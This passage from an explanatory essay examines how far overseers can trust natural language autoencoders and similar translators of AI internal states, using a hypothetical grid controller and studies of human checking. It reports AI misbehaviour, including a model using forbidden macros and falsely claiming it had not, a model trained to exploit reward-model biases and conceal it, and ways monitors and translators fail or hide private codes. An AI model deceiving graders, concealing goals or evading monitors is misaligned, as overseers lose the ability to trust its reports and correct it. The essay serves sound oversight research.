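Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied false claims by running the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary texts. A smaller Claude model split each of the NLA's descriptions into claims and checked them against the text. According to Zhang and Turner, 64% of the claims about themes were true, compared with 28% of those about named people or things and 24% of those about details. False claims were usually related to the text's subject. For example, the description of a text about Korean historical records included a specific historical source that was not in the text.

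The researchers also deleted claims one at a time and measured the change in reconstruction error. Deleting true claims raised the error more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text raised it more than deleting unrelated ones. These were noisy averages, so the test is a weak check on any single claim. Šekrst and Geld point out that closeness to the subject could explain the pattern just as well as truth, because a nearly correct claim helps the reconstructor more than one that is far off.

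The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat with further training, though it might be expected to fall if true claims help reconstruction more than false ones. Zhang and Turner instead found that the share of true claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning. They used a smaller model, less data and a different judge, so the two results may not conflict.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a partial remedy. The researchers trained three NLAs for 50 more steps, rewarding verifiably true claims and penalising verifiably false ones. The descriptions became substantially more accurate, but editing them then had less effect on the model's behaviour. When the researchers applied the reward throughout a long training run, the descriptions became vague and hedged.

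All these accuracy figures are for claims about the input text. The false-claim rate for claims about a model's reasoning is unknown, because there is no text to check them against. Šekrst and Geld suggest treating the rate for checkable claims as a minimum for claims about reasoning. That is a cautious starting point, but the two rates may not be related.

### Five checks, in order

Suppose the grid translator reports: "Line 9 has a fault, and the controller is cutting off district B to relieve it." An overseer with enough time could check it as follows:

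1. Split the translation into claims and compare each one with observable facts.
2. Look for the same claims in translations of neighbouring internal states.
3. Compare each claim with the output of a simple probe.
4. Predict the policy's next action from the translation and see whether the prediction is right.
5. Edit a claim, turn the edited text back into an activation, and see whether the policy's behaviour changes to match.

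For a language model, the first check means reading the original text, and Anthropic says invented details are easy to catch this way. Zhao and colleagues' design makes the comparison even simpler, because its first output is a reconstruction of the text. In the grid, the overseer would look at the meters on line 9. If they show a healthy line, either the translator has misread the controller or the controller is wrong about the line, and both are reasons to hold the action. If they show a fault, they support the first claim only a little, because a language model could have guessed it from the same readings. The meters can't confirm why the controller is cutting off district B.

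The second check uses repetition. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims recurring across tokens were more likely to be true. They use this when reading descriptions, as in one audit where they gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions indicated that the model had worked out 491 in advance. They mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that it had noticed the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. A separate method, which traces the internal features that contribute to an output, confirmed that the model had computed the answer beforehand.

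Repetition can also mislead, because a translator that defaults to "routine balancing" may repeat it through ten successive states of an attack. At about 500 tokens per description, translating ten states also requires generating about 5,000 tokens.

A probe takes far fewer resources. Dingeto tested whether an independent probe would score an NLA's true claims above its false ones, and got an AUROC of 0.82. This rose to 0.96 after the monitored model itself was trained with RECAP, a method that keeps certain facts easy to decode. RECAP covers only facts that the developers choose in advance.

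A probe can also respond to the wrong thing. Denamganaï describes earlier probes that separated a language model's deceptive answers from its honest ones with an AUROC of at least 0.96, but also reacted to some texts that were merely about deception. A probe for a fault on line 9 might react to any unusual load there. The grid's developers should test it on heavy but harmless loads before they treat its agreement with the translation as evidence.

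For the fourth check, a language model reads the translation without seeing the controller's proposed action and predicts what the controller will do. How much a correct prediction is worth depends on what a false translation would have predicted. Suppose the overseer starts with a 60% chance that the translation is right. If a true translation leads to the correct prediction 90% of the time and a false one 85% of the time, a correct prediction raises the chance only to

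$$\frac{0.6\times0.9}{0.6\times0.9+0.4\times0.85}\approx 61\%$$

If a false translation would lead to the correct prediction only 10% of the time, the chance rises to 93%. The overseer should therefore ask about an action that the rival explanations predict differently. A controller relieving line 9 should reconnect district B once the load falls, but one raising its own score might not. In the search-and-rescue experiments, GPT-4 often predicted the next move of agents on a fixed route without identifying why they made it.

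### Editing the explanation

The last check comes closest to testing cause and effect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". At the line break, the NLA's description indicated that the model was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and passed both versions through the reconstructor. If $\Delta$ is the edited reconstruction minus the original one, they changed the model's activation $h$ at the line break to

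$$h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. When the change was strong enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. But the steering succeeded only about half the time, and some endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the change may simply have made that word more likely, whether or not the model had a plan. A second experiment avoided this problem. The researchers asked for an odd number while the system prompt indicated a reward for even ones, and the model almost always gave an even number. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model with the difference. This produced odd numbers more often than steering in a random direction did. The behaviour was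 fragile and did not seem to reproduce on Anthropic's public interface.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret the second result as evidence that the NLA had captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld offer a weaker reading, in which the edit may act like a new line in the prompt and the model may respond to it regardless of what it believed before. One way to decide between the two readings is to make the same edit where the original claim is known to be false, for example at a line break in a text that doesn't rhyme. If the edit works just as often there, its success is not evidence for the claim.

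Suppose an edit works 50% of the time when the original claim is true and 10% of the time when it is false. The first figure resembles the result for rhymes, and the second is invented. If the claim starts with a 60% chance of being true, a successful edit raises that to 88% and a failed one lowers it to 45%. A failure is weaker evidence because an edit can fail even when the claim is true. The plan may sit in another layer or be spread over several tokens, or the reconstructor may have rebuilt it badly.

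To decide quickly which claims to test, Šekrst and Geld propose editing a clause and checking whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, a good reconstruction score is no evidence for that clause, and the overseer should mark it as unverified. If it does, the overseer can use the difference between the two reconstructions to steer the model in a full test. For the grid, the overseer should run the full test in a simulator with a copy of the controller, because steering the live controller could cause a blackout.

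### Claims with no answer to look up

Anthropic used NLAs in its audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before their release. In one example from the Mythos system card (the safety report that accompanies a model), a task prohibited macros, which are small reusable pieces of code. The model used one anyway and added a line saying it had not. The NLA described this line as a trick to mislead the grader, although the model's output contained no such reasoning.

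Anthropic also used NLAs to estimate how often Claude suspects that it is being tested. In a test of destructive coding, the NLA descriptions showed signs of suspicion 16% of the time, although Claude never mentioned being suspicious. They showed such signs on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and in less than 1% of real conversations.

There is no record of the model's beliefs to check these figures against, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should affect how much the model suspects it is being tested. They compared tests with real use, rewrote test prompts to be more realistic, and pushed activations towards or away from the idea of being tested. The NLA's measure generally moved in the expected direction. They claim only that the measure tracks suspicion, and they say a figure of 20% does not mean the model is suspicious 20% of the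 time.

Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state responds to these changes, but object that it might encode something else, such as how artificial a prompt looks. That explanation fits the first two changes better than the third, because the researchers derived the steering direction by comparing a prompt that told the model it was being tested with a matched prompt that did not. Even so, the direction could represent testing as a topic rather than a belief that the model is being tested.

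This kind of evidence requires many transcripts and control over the conditions. It can help developers decide before deployment how far to trust a type of claim, but it can't settle whether a claim of that type is true in a particular emergency.

### One state, no history and no time

An emergency may give the overseer a single internal state, no earlier ones to compare it with and only a second to decide. Most of the checks then fail:

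| Check | State seen only once | No history | One second to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observable facts | Works | Works | Works if software makes the comparison |
| Recurrence | Works only if the state lasts several steps | Fails | Fails |
| Simple probe | Runs, but may be wrong on unfamiliar activations | Works | Works |
| Next action | Works if the explanations predict different actions | Works | Usually fails |
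| Editing the explanation | Works in a simulator | Works if the simulator can recreate the state | Fails |

Sampling several descriptions of the same state cannot replace recurrence, because it shows only how consistently the translator answers. A slow translator such as an NLA may not finish a description in time for it to be checked. At 100 tokens a second, a 500-token description takes five seconds.

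The two fast checks can also fail in the emergencies that matter most. An attacker who feeds false readings to the controller may also have falsified the readings the overseer uses for comparison, and a probe trained on ordinary faults may never have been tested on an attack. Šekrst and Geld make a similar objection to the standard advice to confirm an NLA's claims by other means. They argue that those means are available for ordinary behaviour but missing for hidden goals and deception, the cases NLAs are supposed to catch.

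Apart from installing separate meters, operators can prepare by training probes for the most dangerous claims and testing them on simulated attacks.

### When checks fail together

Several checks give much better protection than one only if they miss different cases. The hypothetical detector of unfamiliar states missed 5 of the grid's 100 critical states, and the translator was wrong on 40. If the failures are independent, the translator is wrong on 40% of the states that the detector misses, so the number that escape both is

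$$100\times0.05\times0.40 = 2$$

If the detector misses only states that the translator also gets wrong, all 5 go undetected. This could happen if an attack produced activations that the detector classified as ordinary and for which the translator gave its usual description.

The correlation between the two failures would look modest even in the worst case:

$$\frac{0.05-0.05\times0.40}{\sqrt{0.05\times0.95\times0.40\times0.60}}\approx 0.28$$

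The highest possible correlation here is 0.28, which a developer might dismiss as weak, but it means that every state the detector misses is also mistranslated. Counting the mistranslations among the missed states is more informative. If a test on 100 simulated critical states produces five misses and the translator is wrong on all five, the chance of that result under independence is $0.4^5$, or about 1%. If the translator is wrong on three, the test is too small to settle the question.

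Any further check is also less useful if it fails on the same attacks as the earlier ones. A probe that catches 80% of mistranslations, independently of the other failures, would cut the expected number of attacks that escape from 2 to 0.4. If the probe fails on the same attacks as the detector and the translator, 5 still escape.

Checks are less likely to fail together if they use different inputs and different training data. Checking whether a claim recurs means running the same translator again, so this check shares the translator's defaults. A probe is a separate model, but it reads the same activations. Separate meters rely on neither the translator nor the activations, but they can test only claims about the grid.

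Šekrst and Geld add that a check is independent only if the translator's training could not have adapted to it. An NLA's reconstruction score is not independent, because the verbalizer is trained to improve it. In models built so that the correct answers were known, Dingeto found that standard training consistently led to private codes, in which the reconstruction depended on false wording. Denamganaï looked for a private code in the released NLA by having an outside model reword its descriptions. The typical rewording moved the reconstruction only 2.1% of the way toward the reconstruction for a different conversation, which suggests that the descriptions mostly work as ordinary English. But 5% of the rewordings moved it more than 25% of the way.

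Other checks stop being independent if developers use them as training rewards. If the grid's developers reward the translator whenever the probe agrees with it, the translator may learn to repeat the probe's mistakes, and their agreement will no longer be evidence that either is right. The developers would need a second probe, trained on different data and never used as a reward, to find out whether the translations had become more accurate.

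## Testing whether overseers notice a confident mistranslation

An overseer is unlikely to check a translation without some reason to doubt it, and a confident mistranslation gives none. Developers therefore need to test how overseers respond to confident mistranslations.

### One false "normal" in 25,000

Suppose the grid translator reports "The controller is operating normally" for all 40 critical states that it mistranslates, and gives the same report for the ordinary states. The share of "normal" reports that hide an emergency is then

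$$\frac{40}{999{,}900+40}\approx\frac{1}{25{,}000}$$

Some of the 9,999 mistranslated ordinary states would probably produce a different report, but excluding all of them only changes the figure to about 1 in 24,700.

A "normal" report is therefore almost always right, but it is weak evidence that the state isn't critical. Before reading the report, the overseer knows that 1 state in 10,000 is critical. A "normal" report lowers that chance to 1 in 25,000, a reduction by a factor of only 2.5. A translator that was right on 99% of critical states would have lowered it by a factor of 100.

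An overseer who reads one report a minute for eight hours a day will receive a false "normal" about once every 52 working days. In between, the overseer will read about 25,000 accurate reports and learn to trust them. Because the false reports have exactly the same wording as the accurate ones, no reader can tell them apart from the text alone. The overseer needs other evidence, such as the sensor readings, a familiarity score or a second opinion.

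### Setting up the test

The test needs states that developers already know how to translate correctly. They can get these from planted facts and paired simulations. Overseers receive accurate translations of some states and false translations of others, without knowing which are which. For each translation, they decide whether to allow the AI's action, block it or call for a closer look, and they mark any claim they believe is false. Developers should record the decision and the marked claims separately, because an overseer can miss an error and still make the right decision.

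The false translations should be the translator's own mistakes wherever possible, since errors a developer invents may be easier to notice. Each needs an accurate counterpart of similar length and style, and no overseer should judge both translations of the same state.

The hit rate $H$ is the share of false translations that the overseer flags, and the false-alarm rate $F$ is the share of accurate ones. An overseer who flags everything has a perfect hit rate, so neither figure means much alone. A standard way to combine them is

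$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $z$ converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that $z(0.5)=0$ and $z(0.84)\approx 1$. A $d'$ of zero means that the overseer flags false and accurate translations equally often. An overseer with 80% hits and 40% false alarms has a $d'$ of about 1.1, and so does one with 60% hits and 20% false alarms. They are equally good at telling the translations apart, but the first is quicker to raise an alarm.

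This difference matters when developers vary how a translation is presented. Suppose they word the same claims either confidently ("Line 9 has a fault") or with hedges ("Line 9 may have a fault"), and show the sensor readings to only half of the overseers. The results might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Wording | Sensor readings shown | Hits | False alarms | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
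| Confident | No | 12% | 10% | 0.1 |
| Hedged | No | 35% | 32% | 0.1 |
| Confident | Yes | 55% | 12% | 1.3 |
| Hedged | Yes | 72% | 25% | 1.3 |

Hedging makes overseers more suspicious but no better at telling false translations from accurate ones. When they see only the text, hedging nearly triples hits but raises false alarms just as much, so hits alone are a misleading measure. Only the readings help overseers tell the difference. Hedging would improve $d'$ if the translator hedged more often when it was wrong, which is why one would give it a calibrated confidence score.

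Fluency should be tested separately, by showing overseers the same claims in polished and clumsy sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the writing in their NLA descriptions got steadily worse during training, while the descriptions became more informative on most of their tests. An overseer who trusted well-written text would have preferred the earlier, less informative versions.

Developers should also run the test both with the overseer choosing the topic and with the translator choosing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained activation oracles and found the oracles' fabrications harder to recognise than those of NLAs, because the question gives the oracle a theme to build an answer around. When asked about a model's answer to a request concerning electronic locks, one oracle made up a reason involving memorable brand names. Rewording a question slightly could also shift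 an oracle's test score by 10%. An overseer who asks "Is the controller protecting district B?" may therefore get a plausible "yes" that an open question would not have produced.

### How many judgments, and how many of them false

If overseers flag 50% of false translations and 20% of accurate ones, a test with about 36 independent judgments of each kind has an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If they flag 29% and 20%, the same chance requires about 350 of each. Ten judgments from one person provide less information than ten independent ones, because that person may be generally suspicious or trusting.

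A test in which half of the translations are false makes the overseer look more useful than they will be in operation. With the invented figures for confident wording and visible readings, 82% of the overseer's flags in such a test would be correct. Across the grid's million states, the same overseer would catch 22 of the 40 false "normal" reports but raise about 120,000 false alarms, so only about 1 flag in 5,500 would be correct.

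The overseer does much better when a filter first selects which states to review. The hypothetical detector of unfamiliar states passed on 10,094 states, including 38 of the 40 with critical mistranslations. If the overseer's rates stayed the same on those states, it would catch about 21 mistranslations and flag about 1,200 accurate translations.

However, the rates may change when false translations are rare. People who know that half of the translations are false will probably look harder than people who have read 10,000 accurate ones in a row. At least part of the test should therefore be long and dull, with false translations far apart and no warning about how many there are.

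### A study of 29 readers

Zhang and colleagues showed 29 people, mostly university students, animations of agents moving in the search-and-rescue mission, along with explanations of the agents from four sources: a language model given the rules of the fitted decision tree, a language model given recorded actions, a plain listing of the rules, and a human expert. In one task, participants predicted an agent's next move before and after reading an explanation. In the other, they compared two explanations. In both tasks they marked anything that seemed wrong. The instructions had told them that explanations could contain false reasoning, so they were more alert than an operator might be on an ordinary day.

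The errors they marked were not significantly related to the real ones (p = 0.61). The estimated odds of marking an explanation as wrong were 1.62 times as high when it contained an error as when it did not; an odds ratio of 1 would mean no relationship. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people cannot reliably detect such errors.

The result is too imprecise to establish that. The paper gives a coefficient of 0.482 with a standard error of 0.942, so the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is

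$$e^{0.482\,\pm\,1.96\times0.942}\approx 0.26 \text{ to } 10.3$$

If readers wrongly flag 20% of accurate explanations, an odds ratio of 1.62 means they flag 29% of false ones. They would flag 6% at the lower end of the interval and 72% at the upper end. The data are therefore consistent both with readers who flag false explanations less often than accurate ones and with readers who catch most errors. A larger study could show that detection is poor if its whole interval lay close to 1.

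The choice of participants adds to the uncertainty, because either novices or experts could be better at noticing a mistranslation. Students who have just learned the rules of a simulated rescue know far less than an engineer who has run a grid for ten years, but the engineer has other work to do and has seen thousands of accurate reports.

Participants in the study also predicted the next move significantly better with the decision-tree explanations than with recorded-action explanations, rule listings or no explanation. But when they compared how helpful the explanations were, they did not significantly prefer the decision-tree explanations to the recorded-action ones. A developer who chose between two translators by asking overseers which was more helpful could easily pick the worse one.

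In interviews, some participants admitted that an explanation did not fit the agent's strategy but still rated it at least as highly as the alternative, because it could have been true of a different agent. An overseer who reasons this way will accept "routine balancing" because some grid controller might act for that reason. The test question should therefore be whether the translation describes what *this* controller is doing, not whether the explanation is reasonable.

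Real errors also had no significant effect on how well participants predicted the next move. The estimates are again imprecise, and many of the errors may have been harmless. An explanation can be wrong about a distant room and still correctly indicate that the engineer will go east. Developers of a monitor should give most weight to errors that would change the overseer's decision.

### Physicians and Chinese discharge instructions

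People who rely on machine translation face a similar problem, because they must judge a translation without knowing both languages. In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) tested 65 physicians who knew no Chinese. The physicians read 28 sentences from real emergency-department discharge instructions, each with a Chinese version from Google Translate, and decided whether to give the translation to a patient who reads only Chinese. Three bilingual physicians had already judged whether each translation was accurate and how much harm it could do.

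All the physicians first judged the sentences without help. Then 30 of them received a model's estimate of each translation's quality, given as one of three labels: the translation is consistent with the original, keeps most of its meaning, or keeps only some of it. The other 35 received a *back-translation*, in which Google Translate turned the Chinese back into English.

Mehandru and colleagues scored each decision by the physician's confidence, from 1 to 5. A correct decision adds the confidence and a wrong one subtracts it, so a confident mistake lowers the score the most. On a scale from −100 to 100, quality estimates raised the average from 11.2 to 19.6. Back-translation left it almost unchanged, at 8.6 compared with 7.9.

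On the dangerous translations the order reversed. Only three sentences carried a high or life-threatening risk:

| Sentence | Quality label | Correct decisions with label | Correct decisions with back-translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeons drained the patient's knee | Keeps most of the meaning | 37% | 91% |
| Doses of two antibiotics | Keeps most of the meaning | 53% | 94% |
| Epilepsy diagnosis and medication | Keeps only some of the meaning | 80% | 97% |

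The physicians seem to have followed the label, though three sentences are too few to be sure. When the label was reassuring, about half of them or fewer made the right decision, and when it was the worst of the three labels, most did. The model gave one of the two better labels to seven of the nine translations with at least a moderate risk of harm. Physicians also had more confidence in the quality estimates than in back-translation (2.6 versus 1.6 out of 5), even though the estimates were the worse guide to dangerous errors.

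Back-translation may help partly because it makes physicians more willing to reject any translation. Physicians with back-translations did better on inaccurate translations, but those with quality estimates did better on accurate ones. Translating back adds errors of its own, which can lead a reader to reject a good translation. A greater willingness to reject would also explain why back-translation hardly changed the overall score.

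The sample contained far more errors than physicians would see in a hospital. Thirteen of the 28 translations were inaccurate, and nine carried at least a moderate risk. According to Mehandru and colleagues, a 2019 study by Khoong and colleagues found that 8% of sentences from such instructions posed a risk of significant harm when translated into Chinese. Physicians who see one dangerous sentence in twelve may check less carefully than those who see one in three.

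### More confidence without better translations

Back-translation can also make people more confident in a translation without improving it. In *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality* (2021), Zouhar, Novák and colleagues had 52 English speakers write requests for web forms, such as a note to a hotel, using a system that translated them into Czech or Estonian. The participants could reword their English until they were satisfied. Sometimes the system also showed a back-translation, highlighted words that might have caused errors, or suggested paraphrases.

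Across 2,486 completed requests, back-translation raised participants' confidence by 0.6 points on a five-point scale. Native speakers who rated the final translations found no significant improvement. The correlation between confidence and overall quality was only 0.14. Most translations were good, which left little room for improvement and made any link between confidence and quality harder to detect.

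One of the three Czech systems was a fast, simplified copy of the best one. Its translations had a lower average rating (4.19 against 4.33), but participants were about equally confident in both. Zouhar and colleagues suggest that quick responses may have made up for the lower quality. If this applies to monitors, overseers could trust a translator that answers instantly more than its accuracy justifies.

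The newest of these studies compared four kinds of help. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, recruited 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish and showed them 20 pieces of COVID-19 guidance with Spanish translations. Half were safe to pass on to a Spanish-speaking neighbour, and the other half needed a bilingual person to check them first. Participants decided once without help and again with one of the following:

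- highlighting of words that a model had identified as errors
- a short assessment of the translation written by a language model
- a back-translation
- a table of questions about the English text, each answered once from the original and once from the back-translation

Every aid except the highlighting significantly improved participants' decisions. The tables of questions helped most, and participants also rated them the most helpful and least tiring. The two aids that directly assessed the translation led participants to change their decisions more often, including more often from right to wrong. Participants were also better at recognising good translations than at spotting bad ones, although spotting bad ones matters more for a monitor.

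Ki and colleagues planted errors in good translations, whereas the physicians judged real mistakes. This might explain why Ki and colleagues' participants benefited more from back-translation overall, but the studies also differ in language, subject and readers.

### What carries over to internal states

Zouhar and colleagues distinguish *outbound* translation, in which a writer cannot read the result, from *inbound* translation, in which a reader cannot read the original. All three studies concern outbound translation. Their participants understood the original and could compare it with a back-translation in the same language. A monitor's overseer faces the inbound case, because they can read the translated sentence but not the original, which consists of thousands of numbers.

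Back-translation therefore has no exact counterpart in monitoring. An NLA does convert its description back into an activation, but an activation is a list of numbers, which the overseer cannot compare with the original by eye. A score for the match would work more like a quality estimate than a back-translation. The score could also miss errors, because an NLA's reconstructor can rebuild an activation accurately from a description full of false claims. Mehandru and colleagues note the same weakness in back-translation, where translating back can undo an error and hide it.

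The findings about how people use help are more likely to carry over to overseers. Physicians accepted a model's reassuring label on dangerous sentences, and an overseer may do the same when a monitor attaches "confidence: high" to a mistranslation. Extra text made people more confident whether or not the translation was good, so overseers' confidence is a poor measure of a monitor's quality. Question tables worked better than verdicts, perhaps because they directed readers to specific facts.

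Such a table is easy to adapt to the grid, with independent evidence in place of the back-translation. Suppose the translator reports that the controller is opening a breaker for routine balancing:

| Question | Answer from the translation | Answer from other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Is any line close to its limit? | No | Separate meters: line 7 is at 98% |
| Which district will lose power? | None | Network diagram: district B |
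| Why is the controller acting? | To balance the load | No evidence available |

The first two rows give the overseer a reason to hold the action. The third row is half empty but should stay in the table, because it stops the overseer from assuming that someone has checked the controller's purpose.

### Language models as overseers

If a grid produces a million states, developers will probably need a language model to read most of the translations. They can test this model the same way they would test a person, for much less money. They can give it thousands of translations in two versions that differ only in wording, with each version in a fresh session. If replacing "may have" with "definitely has" changes the model's decision in 150 of 1,000 otherwise identical cases, confident wording affects its decisions, though not necessarily for the worse. The results apply only to the model tested,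 so developers have to repeat the test when they replace it.

Published results can make language-model judges look better than they would be as overseers, because the judges often have easier tasks. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o rank explanations by correctness, but they gave it the true explanation for comparison, which an overseer would not have. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a language-model grader agreed with two researchers on 97% of 186 NLA descriptions. However, the grader had to decide only whether each description referred to a test, which it could do from the text, and not whether the description was true. Bauer and colleagues had much more trouble when they needed a judge that could tell an oracle's good answers from its bad ones.

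A language-model overseer may also share the translator's default assumptions. GPT-4 assumed that agents on a rescue mission were trying to rescue someone, even when it could read their recorded actions. If one copy of a model translated an agent's internal state and another copy checked the translation, the second would probably find "The engineer is going to clear rubble" plausible, so its approval would add very little evidence that the translation was correct.

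Developers can test whether a candidate overseer tends to make the same mistakes as the translator before choosing it. They take states that the translator gets wrong, give the candidate only the sensor readings, and ask what the controller is doing. Suppose each state has eight possible answers, seven of them wrong. If the candidate's mistakes were unrelated to the translator's, its wrong answers would match the translator's about one time in seven. If half of them matched, the two would often be making the same mistake, and the candidate would be likely to approve the mistranslation.

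### Auditors with an unreliable translator

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested a language-model overseer in a very different situation, where it had plenty of time and no action to approve. Its task was to find out what was wrong with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had deliberately corrupted. They had first trained the model on documents about a fictional University of Oxford paper. The paper listed 52 biases supposedly shared by *reward models*, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. The biases included a preference for chocolate in recipes and an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and hide that it was doing so.

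The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It could talk to the corrupted model and, depending on the test version, read NLA descriptions, use an older method for finding concepts in activations, or search the training data. To succeed, it had to discover the common cause, that the model knew of these biases and was exploiting them.

Anthropic reports that auditors without access to the training data succeeded between 12% and 15% of the time with an NLA, and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other tools for reading activations. In a typical success, the auditor got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, ran the NLA over the response and found descriptions that mentioned known biases of reward models. The NLA had not been trained on the fictional documents, but it started as a copy of the corrupted model, so its weights already contained some knowledge of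 them.

This NLA's individual claims are often false, but it still made the auditor at least four times as likely to succeed. The auditor could recover from false leads by repeating experiments, reading descriptions of many activations and dropping ideas that led nowhere. An overseer who has only one internal state to examine and one second to decide can't do any of these things.

The auditors with an NLA still failed at least 85% of the time. If the audit were run ten times and the runs were independent, the probability of at least one success would be 72% to 80%. But someone would then have to work out which of the ten reports was right.

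The results also depended on which layer the NLA was trained on and which data the auditors could search. An NLA trained on a later layer described individual biases but not their common cause, so a developer who had chosen that layer might have concluded there was nothing more to find. When auditors could search only the early training data, which contained the fictional documents, they did well without an NLA, and having one did not help. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the NLA as almost a distraction in that case. Auditors did worse when they could search all of the training data, because they tended to assume that the problem came from the later stages and looked mainly there. A language-model overseer can therefore have its own misleading default, which access to more raw data did not correct in this case.

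The test has two limitations as evidence about oversight. Every audited model had a planted motive, so the experiment measured hits but not false alarms. An auditor that also found hidden motives in normal models would be much less useful. And the corrupted model, the NLA, the auditor and the Claude Opus 4.6 model that graded the reports all belonged to the Claude family, so the experiment could not reveal mistakes that the family shares. Two researchers did grade 22 reports by hand and adjusted the grading rules until the grader agreed with them. One change gave more credit for evidence from the model's internals, which is what an NLA provides. Anthropic calls the game a toy model and advises caution about the results.

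### Choosing a remedy

Of the common remedies, only showing raw signals beside the translation gives a human overseer new information about the state itself, and the overseer may not use it. Participants in the rescue study could watch the agent's movements but still did not reliably mark the real errors. Overseers in a control room could likewise miss errors if they are shown too many sensor readings. A few questions with answers from both sources, as in the table above, are more likely to help, and software can highlight the rows that disagree.

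Planted test cases keep the overseer alert and show how well the monitoring works. Suppose the operators insert two false translations into each eight-hour day. After 50 days they have 100 results, enough to estimate how often the overseer catches false translations to within about 10 percentage points. Real cases would take about 20 years to provide as much evidence, assuming 260 working days a year, and only if the operators learned about them.

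But planting cases may lead the overseer to assume that a real emergency is another drill. The overseer receives about 104 planted cases for every real one, so a false report that the overseer notices is a drill about 99% of the time. To prevent this assumption, the overseer should have to respond in full every time and learn only afterwards whether the case was planted. The control software also needs a record of which cases are drills, so that a response to one doesn't block a necessary action. If the operators always create false translations by changing a line number, overseers will learn to check line numbers and little else.

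An overseer from a different model family helps if it doesn't share the translator's defaults. Suppose 32 of the 40 critical mistranslations repeat a default shared by the translator's whole family, and the other 8 are odd mistakes. An overseer from the same family might catch 10% of the first group and 50% of the second, or about 7 in total. An overseer from another family that caught half of both groups would catch 20. These rates are invented, and the real difference could be much smaller, because different families are trained on much the same text. If the translator and the overseer both default to the assumption that a grid controller is protecting the grid, the overseer won't flag a translation that gives this as the controller's purpose. The overlap test described earlier is therefore a better way to choose an overseer than the developer's name.

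The remedies work best together. A second language model can read every translation and its supporting data, then pass the doubtful ones to an engineer with a short table of questions. Testers can plant mistranslations to measure the model and the engineer separately, which shows whether a missed one got past the model, the engineer or both.

The test should include a separate category of attacks that also falsify the readings shown to the overseer. If overseers do worse on these attacks with the readings than without them, the monitor should take its comparison data from separate meters.
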